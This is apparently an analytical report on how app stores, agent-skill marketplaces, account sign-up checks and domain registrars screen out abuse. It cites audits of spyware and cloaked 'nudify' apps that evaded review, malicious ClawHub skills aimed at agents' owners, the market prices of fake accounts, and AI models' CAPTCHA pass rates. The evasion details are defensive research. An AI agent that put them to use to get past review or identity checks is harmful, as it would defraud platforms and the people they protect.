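Gatekeepers now have much more new software to screen. Apple received 9.1 million submissions in 2025, 17% more than the 7.77 million that MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) reported for the year before. New releases have grown faster. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, cites estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that they rose 30% in 2025, to about 600,000, and then doubled in the first half of 2026, to about 560,000. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* (2026) cautions that Sensor Tower extrapolates from incomplete data, but trusts the broad trend.

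The usual explanation for the boom in submissions is vibecoding, in which someone describes an app in ordinary words and an AI tool writes the code. The Information calls it the likely cause, partly because the boom began in the year when Anthropic and OpenAI released their coding tools. Nobody has published a count of how many submissions AI wrote. Most of the people submitting apps seem to be ordinary developers with a faster tool. The Star describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. He spent about seven weeks on his first and about a week on his next, which turns photos into digital postage stamps. Developers like him are not agents publishing software by themselves, but their apps join the same review queue.

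Apple says its review process has "seamlessly scaled". In April 2026, 9to5Mac reported that an Apple spokesperson had denied that reviews were taking longer. Apple said it had handled more than 200,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, at least 14% above the 2025 weekly average of about 175,000. It put the average review time at 1.5 days and said 90% of reviews were done within 48 hours. A human still reviews every submission, with growing help from AI tools.

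But Apple promises a much higher standard on its developer website, with 90% of submissions reviewed in less than 24 hours. A developer's post on Apple's forum, *App Stuck Waiting Review (routine update)* (2026), quotes a confirmation email that gives different figures, with half of apps reviewed within 24 hours and over 90% within 48. The developer's app had been waiting for six days.

Outside data suggest a moderate slowdown, with some periods of much longer delays. Runway's *App Store and TestFlight review times* tracks submissions by teams that use the company's release software. From August 2024 to January 2025, the monthly average wait before a review began ranged from 6 hours 38 minutes to 11 hours 20 minutes. Choicely reports that the same tracker showed a range of about 6 to 14.5 hours from February to September 2026. The simple average of the monthly figures rose from 8.7 hours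 in the earlier period to 10.5 in the later one. The review itself lengthened from about one hour to 2 hours 21 minutes.

Runway's figures probably understate how long developers in general wait, because its customers tend to be established teams sending updates and its averages leave out extreme values. Apple's own average of 1.5 days is more than three times as long as Runway's typical wait. webtoapp.design's *We Published 238 Apps* covers a small sample of 245 updates, of which 74% got a first answer within 24 hours and 88% within 48 hours, slightly short of even Apple's looser standard.

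*Mac App Store Review Times Increasing* (2026) collects developers' complaints from March to October. Many report waits of about five days for Mac apps. These are a small part of the total, so their reviews could get much slower without moving Apple's average. In August the developer Marco Arment wrote that most reviews seemed to be taking six days or more, and that the delays had begun suddenly about a month earlier rather than building up with AI coding over the year. If he is right, the flood of apps is only part of the explanation, and something inside Apple may also have been at fault.

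Review times are a poor guide to how carefully reviewers check apps, and rejection rates are hard to interpret. Apple rejected 24.8% of submissions in 2024 and 23% in 2025. Better coding tools may have produced apps with fewer crashes, or busy reviewers may have let more through. Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), which it gave to the UK's competition regulator, will settle part of the argument about speed, because it requires Apple to publish the share of British developers' submissions that it reviews within 24 hours. The first report is due by 31 March 2027. Apple must also report rejections, removals and appeals, but it doesn't have to estimate how many harmful apps its reviewers approved.

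## What outside audits found after review

Most of the available evidence on what review misses comes from outsiders. They can't see the submissions a gatekeeper rejects, but they can examine what reached the public and sometimes work out how long it stayed there.

### Harmful apps on Google Play in 2019 and 2020

Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021), in *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, studied app stores without the stores' help. They used data from a NortonLifeLock security app, which reported each potentially harmful app it found on a customer's phone and, where possible, which store that app had come from. The data cover 11.7 million phones and 8.8 million distinct app files between January 2019 and February 2020. Because one company's definition of a harmful app may be unusual, the researchers counted a file only if at least four of the scanners on VirusTotal,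 which checks files with many security products, also flagged it.

Researchers using data from Norton's customers could confidently trace 197,000 potentially harmful files to the software that installed them, and 81,000 of those came from Google Play. These were versions of about 56,000 apps, at a time when the store held roughly 2.87 million. That is about 2%, but the figure is very rough because the 56,000 apps appeared over fourteen months, the 2.87 million is a count at one moment, and Norton's customers can't have installed everything in the store. "Potentially harmful" also includes adware, whose main harm is intrusive advertising.

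Shen and colleagues estimated how long each file stayed available in a store by measuring the time between its first and last new installations from that store. If one customer installed a file on 1 March and another on 1 June, the store had presumably offered it for at least 92 days. Harmful files stayed on Google Play for an average of 77.6 days. Malware alone averaged 78.7 days, so adware doesn't explain the long stay. Harmful files lasted about 30 days in the stores run by the Chinese phone makers Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo, and 53 days in Samsung's.

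The 77.6 days is a lower bound, since a file may have stayed in the store after the last Norton customer installed it. It is also an average for files, and every update to an app creates a new file whose days are counted from zero. The researchers separately followed 1,349 Google Play apps whose successive versions belonged to different families of harmful software, and these lasted 250 days on average. This sample favors long-lasting apps, because an app needs time to accumulate versions, but it shows how much longer an app can last than any one of its files.

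These figures don't measure how quickly Google acted on a warning, because the researchers counted from when Norton's software first detected a file, and Google may have learned of it much later. The study also found that Google removed 91.4% of the harmful files, but that figure is probably too high. The researchers assumed that the store had removed a file if no customer installed it again, but installs would also stop if the developer replaced the file with a new version.

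Removal also had limited effect. Harmful apps stayed on phones for about 20 days on average, even though the security app warned the owner. Samsung's tool for moving to a new phone copied 14,000 of them onto about 35,500 new devices, where they lasted another 93 days on average. About 3,500 files appeared in a second store after disappearing from the first. The 651 that moved into Google Play reached 3,003 phones there, compared with 964 in the stores they came from. This is the displacement the theory predicts, although 3,500 is under 2% of the files that the researchers could trace. They could follow only identical files, so they would have missed anyone who altered an app before resubmitting it.

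Google made progress against at least one threat with its later checks. For a family of apps that impersonated popular software, the number of active files on Google Play fell from 322 in January 2019 to 106 in February 2020, and the number of newly infected phones fell by about three quarters.

The data end almost four years before Google began to require developers with new personal accounts to test their apps with a dozen people, and well before AI tools could write a whole app. Harmful apps may therefore last for more or less than 77 days today. The method would still work, because it needs only a security company that has many customers and is willing to share its records.

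### Spyware on Apple's store

Osservatorio Nessuno's *UltraMob* (2026) describes a case from late 2026 in which spyware got through app review. The Italian digital rights group found it inside MySupport, an iPhone app that claimed to help Italian users diagnose problems with their mobile network. The spyware could record sound, track the phone's location and copy contacts and photos. The group attributes it to Robco, a previously unknown Italian surveillance company.

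Apple acted against the spyware app UltraMob after a warning from Amnesty International, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *For months, malware stayed on Apple’s App Store*. anoni.net's *UltraMob, spyware listed on the App Store for about six months* (2026) reports that Apple said it found hidden code collecting users' data without disclosure and removed the app on 7 October.

Other accounts date the removal earlier, with Freedom of the Press Foundation giving the end of September and Punto Informatico's *UltraMob* the start of October. The developer released the last update on 30 September, which may have caused the confusion. If 7 October is right, MySupport was available for 188 days after its first listed release on 2 April.

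Apple reviews updates as well as new apps, and MySupport's listing showed eleven releases, so the app must have passed review many times. Osservatorio Nessuno analysed only the last four releases, all from September, and the first seven may have been harmless. Apple's reviewers approved the spyware at least four times. The app was in the store for six months, but the spyware may have been there for as little as 33 days.

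The spyware was easy for reviewers to miss because it stayed inactive until its operators switched it on for a chosen person. A reviewer who tried the app would probably have seen an ordinary network tool. Its permissions also looked reasonable. For example, a call-quality test gave the app a plausible reason to ask for the microphone. Amnesty's Donncha Ó Cearbhaill observed that there is no very clear line between the data a spyware operator wants and the data some legitimate but intrusive apps collect. Rejecting every app that asked for a lot of data would therefore produce many false positives.

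The identity check failed in a different way. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) reports that the publisher, a small Italian company called MKV, had the same administrator as Robco. Osservatorio Nessuno thinks the operators probably used MKV, which has since closed, to pass Apple's developer verification. Apple's check seems to have worked as designed, confirming that a registered company held the account without identifying the surveillance firm behind it. A firm with government clients can easily afford to set up another company, so the price of a new identity deters it much less than it would a small-time fraudster.

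The operation continued after Apple removed MySupport from its store. Its Android version had never been on Google Play and spread through fake support pages for Italian mobile operators. In mid-October, about a week after the removal, a new page appeared that imitated Italy's lottery and offered gift cards to visitors who installed the spyware. Osservatorio Nessuno found that AI had generated much of that page. The fake pages were all under a single domain, parts of which had been in use since November 2025. By suspending that domain, a registrar could have taken all the pages offline without hurting anybody else, which an app store couldn't do.

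The known harm is small. The Hacker News cites an estimate of fewer than 5,000 downloads, and the researchers found no victims. But this kind of spyware is aimed at a few people, who might never find out they were spied on.

### Apps that change after approval

*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a much larger operation, which WIRED had exposed the day before. "Nudify" apps use AI to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude or sexual images. Investigators linked more than 400 apps and websites that posed as language tutors, workout coaches or pet-photo editors but could open a hidden tool for making such images.

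Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) identifies the investigator as Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics. According to Bouchaud, each app contacted a server when someone installed it, and the server selected whether to show that person the innocent version or the explicit one. People who arrived through certain adverts on Facebook or Instagram were more likely to see the explicit version.

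AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps. The total of 400 includes websites and apps from Google's store, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a removal rate. Google also removed a substantial number, according to Gangwar, who doesn't say how long the apps had been available. Meta told WIRED that it had banned the operator in 2025, many months before the two app stores acted, but the operator was still managing to advertise on Meta's services.

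Apple said the apps had followed its rules at review and that the developers later replaced the content of a website the apps displayed. It had already removed tens of thousands of apps in 2025 for turning fraudulent after approval. But Apple's explanation differs from Bouchaud's, and the remedy depends on which is right. A second review a month later would catch developers who had swapped the content for everybody, but if a server shows the new content only to selected users, a reviewer could open the app every day and see only the pet content. The store would then have to test the app as an ordinary customer who had followed one of the adverts, which is roughly what outside investigators do.

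Some of these apps weren't well hidden. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *애플·구글 앱장터서 부모 통제 켠 13세 계정이 누디파이 앱 135개 내려받았다* that the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, downloaded 135 nudify apps from Apple's and Google's stores using an account for a 13-year-old with parental controls switched on. The stores' age ratings rely on what developers declare about their own apps, and a developer willing to disguise an app will presumably lie about its age rating as well.

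No one has reported that an AI agent published any of these apps. The operators were people and companies with money to spend on them. But to get into the stores, they needed a plausible app and an account in the name of someone who could pass for a developer, and an agent can produce the app cheaply.

### Whether a few finds can support an estimate

UltraMob set off an argument between two bloggers who write about Apple over how unusual such cases are. Heer (2026), in *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple’s App Store for Months*, wrote that nobody knows, and that it "would be irresponsible to speculate" that the store is infested with similar apps. He then undercut this position by quoting a remark that if you find two ants in your kitchen, you should assume there are more.

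Tsai (2026), in *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store*, argued that it was not irresponsible to extrapolate from the bad apps people had found. If there were few bad apps, the people finding them would have to be lucky or have examined a large part of the store, and he thought neither seemed likely.

Tsai's argument works if people search more or less at random. If a researcher examines 10,000 random apps out of Apple's 2.2 million and finds one that is spyware, the best estimate for the whole store is 220. With only one find, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to about 1,200. That wide range is still much better than no estimate, and even its low end is higher than the one app found.

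Osservatorio Nessuno found MySupport by following a lead, not by searching Apple's store at random or exhaustively. While investigating the phishing pages, it found a file that referred to a particular iPhone app, and it looked that app up in the store. This search could have succeeded just as easily if MySupport had been the only spyware there, so we can infer very little from it about how many others there are. It does suggest that spyware without a clumsy phishing campaign would be harder to find, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

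Case reports could support an estimate of the total number of malicious apps if several teams searched independently and compared their lists. If one team found 20 malicious apps and another found 30, with 10 on both lists, the second team found half of the apps on the first team's list. It presumably found about half of all malicious apps too, so the total would be around 60. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. But security researchers probably follow the same kinds of lead, so their lists would overlap more than if they had searched independently, and the estimate would be too low.

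The two bloggers moved closer to agreement. In *Is the App Store 'Infested' With Malicious Apps?* (2026), Heer said he preferred real numbers but would bet Tsai was right that there were many more apps like UltraMob. He still doubted that a typical user downloading an app at random would get one. Tsai replied that this was a different question, because most apps get few downloads, and what the store contains can differ a lot from what its customers encounter.

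Any estimate depends heavily on whether it counts apps or downloads. UltraMob had fewer than 5,000 downloads. Gangwar mentions an earlier group of 38 nudify apps, found on the two stores in 2026, that had 483 million downloads in total. Those 38 apps would be a tiny share of either store's catalogue, but they averaged more than 12 million downloads each. Tsai hopes that popular apps are safer because more people look at them, but he also points out that hobbyists keep finding scams at the top of the charts.

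He compares Apple's published totals to a car maker's count of the collisions its safety systems prevented, when the public wants to know about deaths per mile driven. The equivalent for an app store would be harmful downloads per million downloads. Apple has the download records to calculate this for the apps it removes but doesn't publish the result, and outsiders can't calculate it themselves.

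### Scanning a whole marketplace for agent skills

Agent skills are much easier to inspect than Apple's two million apps, which nobody outside the company can inspect thoroughly. A skill is an add-on package that an AI agent loads to perform a task, often little more than a page of written instructions and perhaps some code. Researchers can download every skill in a marketplace and scan them all in a few days.

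In early 2026, several security companies audited ClawHub, the public marketplace for skills (add-ons) for the open-source agent OpenClaw. An agent may have access to its owner's files, passwords and messages, and a malicious skill can turn that access against the owner. Almost nothing restricted who could publish a skill, since a week-old account on the code-hosting site GitHub was enough.

Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February and judged 341 of them malicious, or 12%. Later that month, it found 824 among about 10,700. Another security company, Antiy, counted 1,184 malicious skills from twelve publisher accounts. Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 20%, and Snyk found security flaws in 36.8% of the skills it scanned.

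These figures differ partly because the companies counted different things. Snyk's 36.8% covers any security flaw, including honest mistakes such as a password left in the code. The share is much lower under stricter definitions.

| Audit | What it counted | Skills | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Snyk | Any security flaw | 1,467 | 3,984 | 36.8% |
| Snyk | At least one critical flaw | 534 | 3,984 | 13.4% |
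| Snyk | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Koi Security, first audit | Judged malicious | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi Security, second audit | Judged malicious | 824 | about 10,700 | 7.7% |

The date of an audit matters almost as much. Between Koi Security's two audits, the number of malicious skills on ClawHub more than doubled, but their share of the catalogue fell by a third because the catalogue nearly quadrupled in size. Bitdefender's 20% and Koi Security's 7.7% could both have been right when they were measured, since 900 malicious skills would be 20% of the catalogue when it held 4,500 skills and about 8% when it held 10,700.

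The audits also covered different sets of skills. Snyk included skills from a second marketplace, which may partly explain why it confirmed so few malicious ones. Antiy's 1,184 appears to be a running total that includes skills ClawHub had already removed, so dividing it by the number available at any one time would give a meaningless rate.

The twelve accounts published almost 100 malicious skills each, on average, so very few people may have been behind them. Koi Security traced 335 of the first 341 malicious skills it found to what looked like a single campaign. A handful of very active publishers, rather than one publisher in eight, may therefore account for the 12% rate. If ClawHub had limited each new account to ten skills, twelve accounts could have published at most 120. The attackers could have got around this limit by letting a hundred accounts age at the same time, but a hundred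 similar accounts are easier to notice than one.

None of these percentages is a miss rate. ClawHub's miss rate was close to 100%, because it rejected almost nothing and so let in nearly every malicious skill submitted. The 12% is better understood as the share of submissions that are abusive when a new marketplace is popular, almost unguarded and open to software. Few other measurements of that share exist, because established gatekeepers don't publish data on the submissions they reject.

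### How far the scanners can be trusted

A catalogue-wide scan depends on the quality of the scanner, and the scanners' results differed widely. If ClawHub had rejected every skill that met Snyk's widest definition, it would have blocked about 18 other skills for each one that Snyk confirmed as malicious. Many of those others had real flaws that needed fixing but weren't attacks on anybody.

*Malicious Or Not* (2026), a study of more than 238,000 skills, disputed automated scans that had marked up to 46.8% of the skills in a single marketplace as malicious. Those scanners judged a skill mainly by its written description. When the researchers also considered the code repository each skill came from, almost all of the flags disappeared. A skill that manages a company's servers has to ask for passwords and run commands, and so does one that steals passwords, so the description alone is often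 not enough to tell them apart. Similarly, MySupport's request for the microphone looked normal to Apple.

The lowest figure could still be wrong. A scanner that considers context can clear a harmless skill that looks alarming, but it can also clear a harmful one whose author built a respectable-looking repository, which an agent can do in minutes. To find out which scanner is right, somebody has to examine a random sample of skills by hand, including skills that every scanner passed. If around 8% of the catalogue is malicious, a few hundred skills would be enough for a useful estimate, and a sample of 400 would have a margin of error under three percentage points.

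ClawHub added screening in February 2026, when it began sending every skill to VirusTotal. It automatically approved skills with a clean result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked any that VirusTotal judged malicious. It also rescans its whole catalogue daily, which is more than Apple or Google is known to promise for ordinary apps. Rescanning can catch threats that the scanner missed at first but has since been updated to detect, though it doesn't help when a skill fetches harmful instructions from a website after installation, because the file being rescanned never changes. OpenClaw's developers warned that a carefully worded malicious instruction could still get past the scanner.

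## What the price of fake accounts says about identity checks

Outsiders can download an app and examine its code, but they usually can't tell who controls an online account. They can, however, find out what fake accounts cost, because spammers and fraudsters often buy them in bulk from specialist sellers. The price roughly measures how hard a sign-up check is to pass. Apple's count of refused accounts doesn't show how much fraudsters spent on the accounts that got through.

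### Why the price is a measure

Suppose a seller can get an account past a check for 10 cents and charges a dollar. A rival who can do the same will charge 50 cents, and another will charge 20, until the price is close to the sellers' costs. The price is then roughly the cost of the cheapest way any seller knows to pass the check, including the cost of failed attempts. A fraudster who can buy an account never has to pay more than that price for one, however strict the check looks.

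Much of the trade in social media accounts is easy to observe. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found over 38,000 listings on open marketplaces and fewer than 100 on underground ones.

The best evidence that fake accounts cost more when checks are stronger comes from phone-verified Google accounts. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) draws on 4,695 of these accounts, bought over ten months, and on Google's data about 300,000 more. When sellers found a cheap supply of phone numbers, the market price fell by 30–40%. Google then penalised the phone carriers that abusers used most, and the price returned to its earlier level. This is one episode with no comparison group, but the price moved in the expected direction twice. Slides on the same research, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas,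 Iatskiv and colleagues), recommend watching prices as "an early warning of failing defenses".

### What happened after Twitter's purge

An advertised price can also fail to reflect a change. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers between June 2012 and April 2013. They had Twitter's permission, and some of them worked at the company. They typically ordered 1,000 accounts at a time and repeated the order every two weeks where they could. The median price was 4 cents an account. Sellers rarely raised their prices, and never by more than 3 cents. They filled 90% of orders within three days.

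The researchers used the accounts they had bought to work out what the sellers' accounts had in common, and found several million more. Twitter then disabled an estimated 95% of the accounts these sellers had registered. The researchers immediately placed new orders and received 14,067 accounts, of which Twitter had already suspended 90%. Two weeks later they bought another 6,879, of which 54% were already suspended. The advertised price hardly changed throughout.

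But buyers want accounts that work. At 4 cents each, with nine out of ten useless, a working account cost 40 cents just after the purge. Two weeks later it cost about 9 cents. Twitter had raised the real price tenfold for a short time, and anyone who looked only at the advertisements would have missed it. (Sellers normally replaced dud accounts within 48 hours, which would soften the blow, but one of them explained that everybody's stock had gone.)

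The price probably came back down so fast because Twitter had removed the sellers' stock without making new accounts harder to create. Sellers had typically registered accounts a month before selling them, and they could replace the lost accounts at much the same cost as before. Thomas and colleagues concluded that a lasting effect would require a better check at registration.

The purge seems to have harmed few honest users. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests fraudulent. That would mean about six wrongful suspensions per 100,000, not counting honest users who gave up without asking for reinstatement.

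### Prices today

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of passing one sign-up check, the code that a service texts to a new user's phone. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in 2025, introduced the index. It covers more than 500 online services in 197 countries, including social media, online banks and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, so it includes several kinds of account that an AI agent might want. According to the index's *Methodology*, the research team found 17 sellers of phone verifications and ranked them by web traffic. A script collects prices and available stock from a few of the largest, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to sellers with more stock.

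The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025.

| Country | Average price | Service | Average price |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Shopify | $0.08 |

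Phone verification for a fake account costs about 60 times as much in Japan as in Russia, while verification for WhatsApp costs only about 13 times as much as for the cheapest services. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. The strength of a phone check therefore seems to depend at least as much on a country's telephone rules as on what the online service does. Meta disabled over a billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, yet phone verification for such an account still cost about 8 cents.

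A working account can cost more than these prices because some verification attempts fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If both charged the US average of 26 cents and gave no refunds, each verified account would cost $1.24 with the first and 29 cents with the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many services now recognise and block cheap virtual numbers, but a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's.

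One SIM card can also verify accounts on hundreds of services. Sellers recover its cost on the popular ones, and whatever they earn from the rest is nearly all profit. Fake accounts on a small service may therefore be cheap because sales for Facebook have already covered the SIM card, and the small service can do little about that. According to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*, police in Europe seized 40,000 active SIM cards in October 2025 from a network whose customers had set up almost 50 million fake accounts. That is almost 1,250 accounts per card, although the network had presumably used up many other cards before the raid.

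Demand also affects the price of fake accounts. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. WhatsApp and Telegram users can see which country a number comes from, so anyone using those apps to influence an election needs local numbers. A Facebook account from one country can post about another's politics without most readers noticing. Japan's strict rules therefore protect services that show or check a number's country much better than those that accept any number.

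Governments have begun to restrict the supply of phone numbers used to verify fake accounts. In April 2025 the UK passed a law against SIM farms, banks of SIM cards run for this purpose, and Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers* adds duties for mobile operators. If these measures work, the price of a British verification should rise well above 10 cents. A Russian ban on registering accounts for other people led sellers to stop offering Russian numbers in September 2025, but sellers based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

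### Puzzles

Each sign-up check relies on something being scarce. A CAPTCHA relies on the human ability to see and think, which people were selling cheaply long before AI could compete. Google (2015) put the price of 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs at $1, compared with about $170 for 1,000 Google accounts. In the Twitter study, 92% of sellers' attempts failed when Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA, but accounts still cost 4 cents. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, even a CAPTCHA that stopped 99% of attempts would add only 10 cents to the cost of each account, about the price of a British phone verification.

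AI models have since become good at these puzzles. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) found that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and that every model solved far fewer. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%. Its score was 79% when distracting material surrounded the puzzle and 62% on harder versions of five of the types.

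Watching how the model solved the puzzle made more difference than making the puzzle harder. Song and colleagues reran eight of the puzzle types, this time requiring the clicks and drags to fit a proper attempt. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88% to 24%, and the best result was 45%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is encouraging for gatekeepers, but it comes from a simulation with fixed rules, and newer models will probably do better. A model that passes 45% of the time also has a 95% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

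*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) argues that a 50% pass rate is a critical failure and that a robust defence has to push it close to zero. That seems right for a page that guards sensitive data, where one success does the damage. For bulk sign-ups, a 50% pass rate only doubles the attacker's tiny cost.

Harder puzzles also shut out people. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested images with hidden objects as a possible basis for new CAPTCHAs. On one family of images, people were right 69% of the time and models 47%, so people did better but still got almost a third wrong. On another, people were right 71% of the time and the best model 88%, so a site that used those images would let that model in more often than people.

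An agent that works for someone can also ask that person for help. In *AgentBay* (2025), 36% of an agent's CAPTCHA attempts failed, but success rose above 95% when a person could take over for 15 to 30 seconds. Helping with 1,000 sign-ups would therefore take a person between four and eight hours, which is a nuisance for an entrepreneur like Sam but would hardly stop a fraudster.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

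An email check relies on mailboxes being scarce, so it is only as strong as the mail company's own sign-up check. In 2012–13, Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address sold for $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without one, so the check added less than 2 cents per account. AI can hardly reduce that cost much, because sellers had already automated email confirmation.

Phone verification has raised the price of fake accounts more than puzzles or email checks have, because it relies on a physical SIM card or a number that a telephone company controls, and no AI model can produce either. In 2012–13, sellers advertised Facebook accounts at 10 cents without a verified phone and at 45 cents to $1.50 with one. But verifications were never very scarce, and advertisements at the time offered them alone for 10 to 25 cents. Buyers now pay a similar 8 to 26 cents for verification on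 many services, so capable AI agents can't be the cause of the low prices.

### Identity documents and faces

Document checks rely on only the right person having a passport or driving licence, but thieves can sell the same scan many times. AMLTRIX, an anti-money-laundering project, found that some sellers offered British identity packages for less than £30, The Independent reports. The project's co-founder said that criminals can buy full packs, each with an ID scan and a selfie, cheaply and in bulk. AI image tools make it easier to produce a convincing picture of a document, but they can't add a fictional person to a government's records. A fraudster therefore still needs a real person's identity to get past a gatekeeper that compares the details with those records.

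A live face check requires a particular person in front of the camera, which a stolen scan can't provide. Biometric Update, also citing AMLTRIX, reports that cryptocurrency accounts that have already passed identity checks sell for $200–400, almost ten times as much as raw identity data. AMLTRIX takes this as a sign that criminals often fail the face check when they try it themselves. UK business bank accounts cost even more, at £900–2,000.

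The markup is limited evidence of how often attempts pass the identity checks. If sellers had no costs except identity packs, used a new pack for every attempt and made no profit, a price ten times that of a pack would mean that one attempt in ten succeeds. The real pass rate could be much higher, because sellers also have to pay for labour and want a profit, or lower if they reuse packs. Part of the price may also reflect how useful a verified account is for laundering money. These are also asking prices in a market where fraud is common. Biometric Update notes that the most expensive passports on offer are often scams aimed at other criminals.

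Even so, the price is worth watching. Software that generates faces and video threatens the face check more directly than any other check, because it imitates what is supposed to be scarce. If AI starts to beat these checks reliably, the gap between the price of a verified account and the price of the identity data behind it should shrink. Verified accounts sell for almost ten times as much as the data, which suggests that this hasn't happened yet, at least for the sellers AMLTRIX looked at.

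The price of a fake account doesn't show how many honest people an identity check turns away, and remote checks turn away many. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), which involved the US General Services Administration, tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. Each product compared a selfie with the photo on an identity document. One treated all demographic groups about equally but wrongly rejected 10.5% of people, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. Another rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others. At a rate of 10.5%, a gatekeeper with 10,000 honest applicants would turn away about 1,050 of them, unless it offered another way to prove who they were. These rates cover only genuine applicants, so they don't show how many impostors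 get through.

### The bill for a thousand accounts

Comparing the prices shows which checks still cost an agent money when it runs many accounts for a dishonest principal. The prices come from different years and sellers, so only their rough sizes matter.

| What the fraudster buys | Cost for 1,000 | What AI changes |
|---|---:|---|
| Solved puzzles | $1 | Can replace the human solver |
| Email addresses | $5–8 | Very little |
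| Phone verifications, UK | $100 | Nothing directly |
| Phone verifications, Japan | $4,930 | Nothing directly |
| Cryptocurrency accounts past identity checks | $200,000–400,000 | May make documents and faces easier to fake |

Puzzles and email checks cost almost nothing to pass. Phone checks cost enough to discourage the pettiest spam, and they cost more when the gatekeeper requires a number from a strict country. Only the full identity check costs enough to rule out most uses of a thousand fake accounts, but a fraudster who expects to steal $1,000 through each account would still pay for it.

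That cost also depends on how many accounts one identity can open. If a gatekeeper lets a verified person open a thousand accounts, the fraudster needs only one stolen identity and pays a few hundred dollars in all. A limit per person raises the cost again, and so might a credential proving that its holder is one particular human, if people can't easily sell it. Such a limit would barely affect Sam, since he can pass the check once and keep his agent's forty domains in a single account.

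The faster a platform removes fake accounts, the more often their owners have to pay to get past the sign-up check. Within a month, Google disabled 68% of the first 2,217 phone-verified accounts that Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought, so an account that lasted the month cost about three times the advertised price. A spammer who has to replace an account every day spends only $3 a month if each one costs 10 cents, but $9,000 if each one costs $300.

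## What differences between domain registrars show

The price of a fake account shows roughly what it costs to pass a check, but not how much abuse the check prevents. Domain registrars are good for studying prevention because many of them sell the same product under different conditions.

A registry runs a domain ending such as .com or .top, keeps the master list of names under it and sets the wholesale price that registrars pay. A .com name works the same way whichever registrar sold it, but one registrar may charge $2 and let software buy names through an API, while another charges $12 and confirms the buyer's phone number first. If criminals prefer the first registrar, its lower price or easier purchase process may be the reason.

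### The INFERMAL study

Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, used this variation to study phishing, in which criminals set up fake login pages to steal passwords. ICANN paid for the research. The team began with 534,000 web addresses that three anti-phishing services had listed between August 2023 and January 2024. Many phishing pages are on hacked legitimate sites, whose registrars the phishers didn't choose. To exclude these, the team kept only domain names that were less than 90 days old when listed and that a registrar or registry took offline within a month. That left about 28,000 names from 157 registrars.

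They had detailed data on the prices and services of only 31 of those registrars, which had sold 14,474 of the names. For comparison, they sampled about 15,400 names from the same months, presumably registered for honest purposes, in proportion to each registrar's market share.

The researchers then recorded 73 features of the registrars and endings. They took prices and payment methods from a comparison service and tested many of the checks themselves, for example by signing up with impossible phone numbers. Of the 31 registrars, 26 sent a confirmation email, but only six checked that a phone number worked. The researchers also tried to add "facebook-login-page" to the shopping cart under various endings, and only two registrars stopped them. One registrar's website recommended a version of the name for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

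To find out which features mattered, the team merged the 73 into 14 and fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome varies with one feature while the others stay the same. The outcome was the number of phishing names for each pair of registrar and ending, such as NameSilo and .top. There were 1,066 pairs. The model has the form

log(expected phishing names) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

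where each x is a feature. For the API feature, x is 1 if the registrar offers one and 0 if it doesn't. Since the equation predicts a logarithm, a feature with coefficient b multiplies the expected number by e^b. The API coefficient is 1.608, and e^1.608 is about 5. The reported rise of 401% therefore means about five times as many phishing names, so a pair with 10 expected phishing names would have about 50 if the registrar offered an API. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 6.3 times.

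| Feature | Difference in phishing names |
|---|---:|
| API for registering names or opening accounts | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Each dollar off the ordinary price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Confirming email or phone before purchase | −70% |
| Free security certificates | −81% |

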